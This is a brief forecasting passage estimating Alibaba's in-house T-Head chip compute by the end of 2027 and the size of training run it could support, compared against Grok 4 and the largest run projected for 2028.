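Under the earlier projections, Alibaba would have between 171,000 and 317,000 H100e of T-Head chips in its data centres by the end of 2027. If it diverted all of them from customers and inference to a 90-day training run, it could do between 4 × 10²⁶ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be enough to train a model of roughly Grok 4's scale entirely on Alibaba's own chips, two to three years after xAI did so on Nvidia's. The run would still be only 2% to 4% of the size of the largest one forecast for 2028.
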